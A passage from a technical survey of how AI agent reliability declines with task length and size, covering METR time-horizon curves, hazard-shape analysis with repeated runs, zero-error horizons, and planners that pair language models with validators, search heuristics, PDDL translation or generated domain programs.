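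Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, but his later post doesn't return to it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned it into a theorem. In Zhao's model, every task has a hazard of the same shape *k*, multiplied by a difficulty factor that varies from task to task. The spread of difficulty can take any form, as long as it is the same at every task length. Zhao asks which values of *k* can produce METR's S-curve exactly for some choice of spread.

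Any *k* of at least β can produce the same curve. If β is below 1, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. If β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising, and if β is above 1, it must be rising. The same rule applies to a Weibull curve, so a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the hazard on individual tasks has a shape of at least 0.6. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53.

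The limit runs in only one direction because mixing tasks of different difficulty always pulls the overall hazard down at longer lengths. A rising hazard on each task can therefore look constant or falling in the pooled curve, but a falling one can't look as if it rises. Even if each task had its own hard wall, a wide enough spread of walls would give a curve as gentle as METR's. (With only two groups of tasks, a rising hazard would leave a visible plateau between the two drops. A broad range of difficulty fills it in.)

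The comparison with people also becomes much weaker. The human curve pools people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, which may lower the fitted shape further. A shape of 0.37 doesn't by itself show that a person who has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

### What a second run adds

Running the same task again supplies the missing information. On the two-hour tasks in the example, the agent succeeds 84% of the time if the task is easy and 6% if it is hard. The probability that two runs both succeed, pass^2, is therefore

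(0.84² + 0.0625²) / 2 = 36%

This is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a four-hour task, because with a constant hazard, getting through two hours twice is exactly as likely as getting through four hours once. That holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it holds for any mixture of the two.

With a rising hazard, the third and fourth hours are more dangerous than the first two, so completing two hours twice is easier than completing four hours once. Pass^2 then equals the single-run success rate at some length below four hours. With a falling hazard, the matching length is above four hours. Zhao proves that for tasks of length *t* and a hazard of shape *k*, the matching length is

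2^(1/*k*) × *t*

The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.41 for *k* = 2 and 4 for *k* = 0.5. If each task has a hard wall, the multiplier is 1, because a second run always gives the same result as the first.

Zhao applied this to the individual run results that METR has published for two versions of its suite, with 170 and 228 tasks. For no model did the 95% interval lie entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Estimates for the models with horizons of at least 100 minutes point the other way. Converted into multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets, they are:

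| Model | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15–1.70) | – |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13–1.70) | 1.38 (1.16–1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09–1.45) | 1.36 (1.17–1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12–1.73) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02–1.52) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.59 (1.29–2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.43 (1.21–1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.48 (1.21–2.07) |

A dash means that the model isn't in this group for that suite or has too few suitable pairs of runs. GPT-5 is about as likely to succeed twice on a task from the first suite as to succeed once on a task 23% longer. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would have to be twice as long. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that used four runs instead of two. Averaged over the models, the 50% horizon was about 2.4 times shorter for four successes in a row than for one success, whereas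 a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

### How far to trust the result

These numbers measure how strongly repeated runs of a task agree, and anything else that makes them agree will look like a rising hazard. If a server fault spoils every run that METR starts on the same afternoon, those runs fail together for a reason unrelated to the length of the task. The table therefore uses only pairs of runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart. This doesn't help against faults that persist across batches, such as a broken scoring script. Zhao's test for agreement within batches could easily miss a moderate amount of it.

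Zhao also has to assume that the spread of difficulty is the same among short and long tasks, and that METR didn't choose which tasks to rerun based on their difficulty. METR says its runs often need restarts because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, but the published outcomes don't show whether this happened more often on hard tasks. In Zhao's artificial examples, such a bias pushed the estimates towards a falling hazard, though in general it could push them in either direction.

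The result is also less stable on the second suite. When the analysis is limited to tasks that people completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models has an interval that excludes a constant hazard. On the first suite, three of five models still have intervals that exclude it under the same restriction. The reason isn't known. Random errors in the human times would make a rising hazard harder to detect, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of task.

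Even if all these assumptions hold, a *k* above 1 has two possible explanations. The agent may become more likely to fail as it gets further into a task, for example because it has more text to keep track of. Or a four-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour task from the first minute. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Both are compatible with a fairly sharp limit on each individual task, which METR's curve would hide because it combines varied tasks. GPT-5 always solved one third of the tasks and never solved another third, which also suggests such limits. Zhao mentions similar evidence from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of an agent's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

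### Making one task longer

An experimenter can separate difficulty from length by adding more steps of the same kind. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any decline had to come from carrying out the steps.

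Models that were almost perfect on the first turn still became less accurate over later turns. One possible reason is the growing length of the text the model has to read. Another is that the model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To test this, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the model's earlier turns while keeping the number of turns the same. The model made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

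Larger models got through more turns, but their accuracy still fell when more of their earlier answers were wrong. This effect disappeared when models used reasoning tokens to work through each turn before answering. A plausible explanation is that they calculated each update afresh instead of following the pattern of their previous answers. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single response, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000.

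Self-conditioning matters more for agents than in Tower of Hanoi, where the first wrong move already fails the attempt. An agent repairing software can usually undo a mistake. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, the agent is less likely to recover, and the hazard rises after the first mistake. This should be a smaller problem for agents built on reasoning models than it was for the models of 2024.

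In *A quantitative study of sustained focus in large language models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. Beyond a characteristic length, success fell much faster than exponentially. This amounts to a rising hazard, even though the steps never get harder. Raju and Netrapalli's error model predicts a decline of this general kind, because small disturbances add up until they produce a wrong token.

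Mittal (September 2026) found that a steady exponential decline fitted best in 28 of 36 cases and a threshold fitted best in the other eight. The models were old and small, so these proportions may not hold for current agents. A larger problem is that Mittal's projections don't follow from the stated reliability. With a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, a solver would complete eight steps in a row about 2% of the time (0.61⁸), but Mittal projects 42%, which would require a reliability of about 0.90 per step.

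The average over very unequal cases could be that high. If 42% of the cases had perfect per-step reliability and the rest had 33%, the mean would be 61% and about 42% of eight-step attempts would succeed. Almost none of the cases would have reliability near that mean. At 16 steps the success rate would still be 42%, whereas a uniform 90% per step would give 18%. Mixed difficulty can therefore mislead readers of a step-by-step experiment just as it does with METR's curve, unless the experimenter reports reliability for each case.

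### The zero-error horizon

A 50% horizon doesn't measure how often a model fails on much smaller problems. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (January 2026) proposed a stricter measure, the *zero-error horizon*, which is the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. The tester goes through all the problems of size one, then all those of size two, and so on, stopping at the first error.

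One of the tasks was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. GPT-5.2 got the five-digit string 11000 wrong. It also misjudged whether the parentheses in a short string were balanced. Errors on such small problems are surprising given the model's results on hard benchmarks, and a sceptic can check them by hand. An average score can hide such errors, because one failure among thousands of correct answers rounds to 100%.

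The zero-error horizon shows where a zone of intermittent failure begins, but not how wide it is. If a solver has a sharp cut-off, the horizon is that cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro would have a horizon of zero on the graph version of the Grand Challenge because it failed the smallest problem, even though it solved the largest. A single unlucky run can determine the horizon, and more testing can only lower it.

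The number of problems at each size also matters. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any binary string wrong, whatever its length. Its chance of getting every string right is 60% for the 510 strings of up to eight digits and 36% for the 1,022 strings of up to nine, so its zero-error horizon would typically be eight. A model ten times as reliable would typically reach 11, and each further tenfold improvement would add only about three digits. A model can therefore appear to have a length limit even if its errors don't depend on length.

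Sato also tested the Qwen2.5 family of open models. The zero-error horizon generally rose with accuracy, but not always. Each added digit doubles the number of strings, so checking them all soon takes a lot of computation. Many strings begin with the same digits, and Sato made the test up to ten times as fast by sharing the computation for those beginnings.

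## Planners that combine a language model with search or checking

A classical planner that reaches its time limit returns no plan, but a language model that makes a mistake usually still returns one, and it can look just like a correct plan. In the Blocksworld tests by Göbel and colleagues, all 15 of the classical planner's failures were timeouts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote nine wrong plans for towers of up to 428 blocks, and eight of them had exactly the right number of steps, so a person would have had to trace hundreds of moves to find the mistake.

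Several designs now pair a language model with a program that checks plans or searches for them. They differ in which failures they remove and which remain on large problems.

### Silent failures

Unsolvable tasks show the problem most clearly, since every plan for them is wrong. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* used 100 small Blocksworld tasks, each made impossible by an added goal. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, recognised 27 as unsolvable and returned an empty plan for 19. For the other 54, it wrote a complete plan that couldn't work. When random names replaced the usual ones, it wrote such plans for 79. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks with random names impossible.

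Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly judged six Blocksworld tasks unsolvable and stopped early on them when it worked step by step in the simulator that Göbel and colleagues built. Any Blocksworld task with a consistent goal has a solution, and Haiku found valid plans for four of the six when it wrote complete plans instead.

A timeout doesn't mislead the user, but it doesn't show whether the task is unsolvable or the planner just needed more time. A complete planner can prove that no plan exists, but only by ruling out every state it can reach, which is rarely practical on large tasks.

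A language model combined with a validator returns either a valid plan or nothing, as a classical planner does, so its failures are visible. But a validator can't check whether the PDDL files describe the user's actual problem. In the earlier three-block problem, C is on B and B is on A. If the file wrongly puts C on the table, a four-action plan reaches the goal: unstack B from A, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. VAL accepts this plan because it checks the plan against the file. The real robot arm fails at the first action because C is still on top of B.

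### What a retry is worth

With a validator, the system can discard a wrong plan and ask the model for another. How much this helps depends on whether the model fails at random or always fails on the same problems. Suppose it solves 30% of a set of problems with one attempt each. If every attempt at every problem succeeds independently with probability 0.3, ten attempts per problem will solve about 97% of them on average (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the model always solves the same 30% and never solves the rest, ten attempts still solve 30%.

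Real models fall in between. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the general formula, where ρ is again the chance of success on one problem:

success within *k* attempts = average over problems of 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Extra attempts add little on problems that the model nearly always solves, and nothing on those it never solves. For a given average score, retries therefore help most when every problem has the same chance ρ of being solved on each attempt. If the average score is 30%, ten independent attempts per problem will solve at most about 97% of the problems on average.

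*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports results for a coding agent. Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of about 3,000 tasks. It succeeded in 16% of all attempts and solved 28% of the tasks at least once. The second figure would have been 40% if the chance of success had been the same on every task, and 16% if the model had solved each task either every time or never. It solved no tasks in 20 of the 46 task groups.

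Which model is better can depend on whether a checker is available. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none in all eight. Claude Opus solved only 17 at least once, but six in all eight. A user who can reliably recognise a correct result would do better with eight attempts from Gemini, but Opus looks safer for a user who can't.

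It is also hard to know when to stop, because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, a run of failures doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. After ten failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Retries also change the shape of the success curve. Take a solver that gets each step right with probability 0.99 and ruins the plan with any mistake. If attempts are independent and a validator picks out the correct plans, the formula gives these values:

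| Attempts allowed | 50% size (steps) | Transition width (steps) | Width divided by 50% size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 165 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 269 | 226 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 495 | 233 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 724 | 234 | 0.32 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 200 to 230 steps, while the width of the zone of intermittent failure hardly changes after the first ten attempts. A search program with a time limit behaves similarly, since multiplying its time by a given factor adds a fixed number of objects to the problems it can solve. With enough checked retries, the zone therefore starts to look like a sharp cut-off. The calculation assumes all plans of the same length are equally difficult, so real curves will usually be wider.

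### Generating and checking in a loop

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed making loops of generation and checking the standard way to plan with language models. A language model writes a plan, and a set of programs checks it. If they find a fault, they send the plan back to the model, which tries again. The loop is sound if the checkers are sound, but it is complete only if the model can eventually generate a correct plan for every solvable task.

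*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test with GPT-4, which has no reasoning mode. The researchers took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed in each of three domains and fed VAL's error messages back to it. GPT-4 then solved 82% of the Blocksworld tasks, after 3.7 rounds on average, and 70% of those in Logistics, a delivery domain. It still did poorly in the third domain, Blocksworld with misleading names.

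*Planning in Strawberry Fields* applied the same loop to o1-preview, on harder tasks. Its Blocksworld tasks had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. The last column below is the ceiling for independent retries, counting the first attempt as a round:

| Task | First attempt | Rounds | After all rounds | Ceiling for independent retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24% | 7 | 98% | 85% |
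| Sokoban | 13% | 7 | 44% | 61% |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 10 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% |
| Trip planning | 4% | 4 | 16% | 15% |

In Blocksworld the loop did better than independent retries could, so the error messages probably raised the model's chances in later rounds. Sokoban fell well short of the ceiling, as would be expected if the model could not solve some of the tasks. The close match in the two travel tasks may be a coincidence, because useful feedback on some tasks could offset repeated failure on tasks the model could not solve. The smaller o1-mini gained much less from the loop in Blocksworld, rising from 1% to 10% in four rounds.

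These gains depend on the checker being right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of feedback for GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, the results got worse in almost all domains, largely because it rejected many correct ones. The results improved a great deal with a sound external checker. The level of detail in the feedback often made no difference, and asking the same question again until the checker accepted an answer kept most of the gain. This differs from the o1-preview result in Blocksworld. Perhaps reasoning models make better use of error messages, but the two studies used different tasks, and OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-preview's reasoning.

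Accurate feedback can also be of little help. The simulator returned the new state after each action, but Haiku had to assess its own progress toward the goal. Göbel and colleagues suggest that coding agents gain more from feedback because a failed test shows where a fault is, whereas a legal but useless move in Blocksworld produces no error. This could explain why the simulator raised the number of solved tasks only from 65 to 68.

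Haiku was more useful as a complement to the classical planner. The two Haiku set-ups together solved five of the 15 tasks on which the planner timed out. One of the five was the second-to-last task in the series, solved with a valid plan of 186 actions in less than two and a half minutes. Running all three solvers side by side would have solved 92 of the 102 tasks, compared with 87 for the planner alone. VAL could check every plan, so the extra solvers would add no risk of a wrong answer.

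A loop with a sound checker and a correct problem description thus prevents silent errors. It still fails intermittently, but by returning no plan. On a problem in the zone of intermittent failure, one run may find a plan on its second attempt while another exhausts its budget. The cost of retries also rises steeply with problem size. With o1-preview, the loop cost about $1.27 per Blocksworld task, while Fast Downward, running on an ordinary personal computer, averaged 0.12 seconds on the study's planning tasks. Where no classical planner is available, many attempts by a cheap model can beat a single attempt by an expensive one. On a calendar task, GPT-4o mini with up to 50 rounds reached 97% for $2.48, while a single attempt by o1-mini reached 94% for $2.70.

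### Heuristics written by a language model

Other designs leave the search to a classical planner and use the language model to guide it. Asking the model to assess every state would be far too slow in a search that visits millions. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning in the LLM Era* that early systems of this kind restricted the search so heavily that it was no longer sound or complete. They recommend using the model only while building a planner. The model writes code once, people or programs test it, and the finished planner runs without calling the model again.

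Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write search heuristics as Python functions. Each model wrote 25 per domain from a prompt containing the PDDL domain, two sample tasks, and worked examples of heuristics for two other domains. Each heuristic was then tried in a greedy search on training tasks, and the one that solved the most was kept. A poor heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan, because the search itself applies the rules of the domain.

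They tested the chosen heuristics on 90 larger tasks in each of eight domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB per task. The comparison is with FF, a standard heuristic that estimates the length of a relaxed plan:

| Domain | FF (of 90) | Heuristic by DeepSeek R1 (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
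| Spanner | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 243 | 373 |

The largest training task in Blocksworld had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488, so the heuristic stayed useful on tasks much larger than those the researchers had used to select it. R1's 200 heuristics cost about $6 in total.

Better search guidance can raise the cut-off size much more than extra time can. In the earlier model of a planner with a time limit, each object multiplied the running time by 4. A heuristic that reduces this factor to 2 doubles the 50% size, whereas doubling the time limit adds only half an object.

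Spanner shows such a shift. FF, four of the five models' heuristics and a search with no heuristic each solved exactly 30 tasks. If the set contains 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard tasks, they probably all stopped at the jump in size from easy to medium. R1's heuristic solved tasks well beyond that jump. In Sokoban and Floortile, where no simple rule avoids dead ends, R1's heuristic did no better than FF.

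Both heuristics in the table ran in a slow planner written in Python. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) used the faster planner Scorpion on 720 tasks from the same competition track, and the best hand-made heuristic solved 352. A general heuristic, which a language model had improved over many rounds without seeing these domains, solved 368. So a better conventional planner would close part of the gap between 243 and 373.

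Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, extended the idea to hierarchical planning, in which the user also supplies methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, such as splitting a delivery into loading a truck, driving and unloading. The planner searches for a combination of methods that produces an executable list of actions.

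The model-written heuristics solved 143 of 180 problems when the researchers fixed one model and one search algorithm in advance for each domain. Two hand-made heuristics solved 132 and 130 in the same planner, PyTrich. The 143 figure still involves some hindsight, because it counts the best of the chosen model's candidate heuristics for each problem. Also picking the best model and algorithm after the fact raised the total to 155.

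There was still a sharp cut-off, and in the Robot domain it was the same for every heuristic in PyTrich. Each solved the 11 smallest tasks and none of the other nine, while another planner, PANDA, solved all 20. Meneguzzi and colleagues attribute this limit to the planner rather than the heuristics. The reverse happened in Rover, where PANDA couldn't finish preparing the three largest tasks in time. Grounding may have stopped LAMA in a similar way in some of the Blocksworld series.

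The language models often wrote heuristics that didn't work. Of 928 candidates, 365 failed a basic loading check in the planner, and another 81 loaded but solved nothing. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced a usable heuristic in only one of six domains, mostly because their code didn't fit the planner's interface. But these faults show up before anyone relies on the planner. Once a heuristic is in place, the planner fails like any other search program, by running out of time or memory.

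### Translating the problem for a planner

Classical planners need PDDL files, but most people describe their problems in ordinary language. A language model can translate the description into PDDL and leave the planning to a search program. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* compares this method with having the model plan directly, on 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. The models received the domain file with the four actions and had to write only the task file.

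At 30 blocks, Gemini 3 Flash solved at most 20% of the problems when it wrote the plans itself. When it translated the problem descriptions into PDDL instead, it scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. Translation is much easier because each sentence of the description corresponds to about one line of PDDL, so the model can copy one fact at a time. To write a plan, it has to keep track of where every block is after each move.

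The 100% score counts correct files, though, not plans. The planner timed out on the larger problems, so the researchers compared each file with a correct one and counted a match as a success. Every problem had a solution, so a perfect planner with unlimited time would have found a plan from each matching file. But a user with the same planner and time limit would have received no plan when it timed out. LAMA might have done better, since it solved Blocksworld problems with over 100 blocks in a minute in the DeepMind tests, but the goals in those tests involved at most a few dozen blocks.

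Weaker models also make mistakes in the translation itself. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model without a reasoning mode, scored above 70% up to 80 blocks but only 30% at 100. If the error rate per block were constant, 70% at 80 blocks would imply 64% at 100, so accumulated errors alone don't explain the drop. Of its faulty files, 64% contained facts about the starting position that shouldn't have been there, and 57% left out part of the goal. Giving the model one sentence at a time raised its score at 100 blocks to 100%. Short, separate calls also prevented a collapse in the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution.

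Real descriptions of planning problems are often shorter than the PDDL files needed to represent them. For example, it takes thousands of lines of PDDL to state that a warehouse has 10,000 carts and that the even-numbered ones are in one row. On problems like this, even the best models in the study sometimes lost more than half of their accuracy when they wrote every line themselves. They did much better when they wrote a short Python program to generate the file, and the best ones then solved every size tested. However, generating the file this way does not reduce the planner's work. By the earlier count of 2*n*² actions, a Blocksworld file with 10,000 blocks has 200 million possible actions, which the planner must process before it can begin to search.

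A wrong translation is more dangerous than a timeout, because the planner may find a valid plan for the wrong problem. According to Katz and colleagues, most translation systems use VAL to check syntax but rarely address deeper errors, such as a missing precondition or an unintended side effect.

One way to catch these errors is to run a planner on each draft, as the system in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does. If the planner can't find a plan, the model gets hints about what may be missing and makes a small correction. This can repair a file that leaves out a necessary fact. But a file that allows a plan can still be wrong, as the four-action plan above shows, and a planner may fail on a correct file because the problem is hard.

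*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests a translated domain against plans known to work. If the plan validator VAL rejects one, the translation must be wrong, and the error message shows which action failed or which goal was missed. This test catches missing effects and rules that are too strict, but it can't catch rules that are too lax. If the translation omits the requirement that a block have nothing on it before the hand picks it up, every correct plan still passes. Finding that error requires testing plans that should fail.

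Translation therefore has both kinds of failure. The planner still fails beyond a certain problem size, and below that size the language model occasionally mistranslates the problem. Checking the plan against the translated file cannot reveal a mistranslation.

### Programs that solve a whole domain

A language model can also write a program that produces a plan for any task in a domain without search. For Spanner, the program could simply pick up every spanner on the way. Such a program avoids the timeouts that exponential search can cause, and a user needs to run the model only once per domain.

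In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had models first describe a strategy in pseudocode. A model then followed the pseudocode to write plans for six small tasks, and VAL checked the plans. After correcting the strategy, the model turned it into Python, ran the program on the same six tasks and fixed the faults. The system repeated this with several versions and kept the one that did best.

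Stein and colleagues tested four models on 17 domains, with three runs per domain. The best configuration, with DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 82% of the test tasks on average. In another configuration, the model wrote at least one perfect program in 14 domains. The researchers read the perfect programs line by line and concluded that these programs solve every task the domain's generator can produce, whatever its size. Most of the programs loop over the goals and achieve one at a time, so a larger task only requires more passes through the loop.

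When a language model writes one program for a whole domain, luck affects the program rather than each task separately. In Spanner, one of the three programs GPT-4o wrote in the same configuration solved every test task, and the other two solved none. Because all tasks in a domain then succeed or fail together, a tester can detect a bad program after trying a few tasks. Asking for more programs works like a retry, but one success is enough for the whole domain.

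Other programs were only partly right. In Rovers, DeepSeek's best program solved 60% of the tasks. In Satellite, several programs by Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 all scored 44%, which suggests that they failed on the same kind of case, one that six small test tasks can easily leave out. The result can also depend on the order in which the file lists the objects, so Stein and colleagues ran every task in four random orders and counted it as solved only if all four plans were valid. An imperfect program can therefore fail on some tasks and solve others of the same size. VAL can catch the wrong plans, but rerunning the program on the same input won't normally fix them.

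Greedy search with the FF heuristic solved 95% of the tasks within 45 seconds and 98% within 30 minutes, beating the programs overall. The programs clearly won only in Spanner. A* with LM-Cut solved 53% within 45 seconds and 61% within 30 minutes. The best DeepSeek programs were faster than greedy search on 97% of the tasks that both solved, and their plans were about 1.1 times as long. Producing all of DeepSeek's programs in one configuration cost around $5.50.

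These programs also depend on meaningful names, at least with an older model. When Stein and colleagues replaced the stories in seven domains with other sensible ones, such as a squirrel with nuts instead of a ferry with cars, GPT-4o's average stayed at 76%. With neutral labels such as "action_1", the average dropped to 35%.

A model can also improve the quality of plans. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite its programs and kept the versions that produced the shortest plans. Over eight domains, the programs scored 0.91 on a measure that rewards short plans, compared with 0.93 for leading classical planners. They took about half a second per task.

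A program that passes every test may still fail on other tasks. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* uses proofs to rule out such failures. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It also wrote a proof that, for every task meeting the stated conditions, all actions in the plan are possible and the final state reaches the goal. It succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. In those 12, the programs will not start producing wrong plans as tasks grow.

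The proof depends on conditions that the researchers supply along with the domain. In Spanner, they have to rule out tasks with too few spanners. If the PDDL rules don't match the real workshop, the plan can fail even though the proof is valid. The theorem also sets no limit on running time. A proven program for Tower of Hanoi would still need about a trillion moves for 40 disks. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, which are the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, any program that solves every Sokoban task must take impractically long on some of them.
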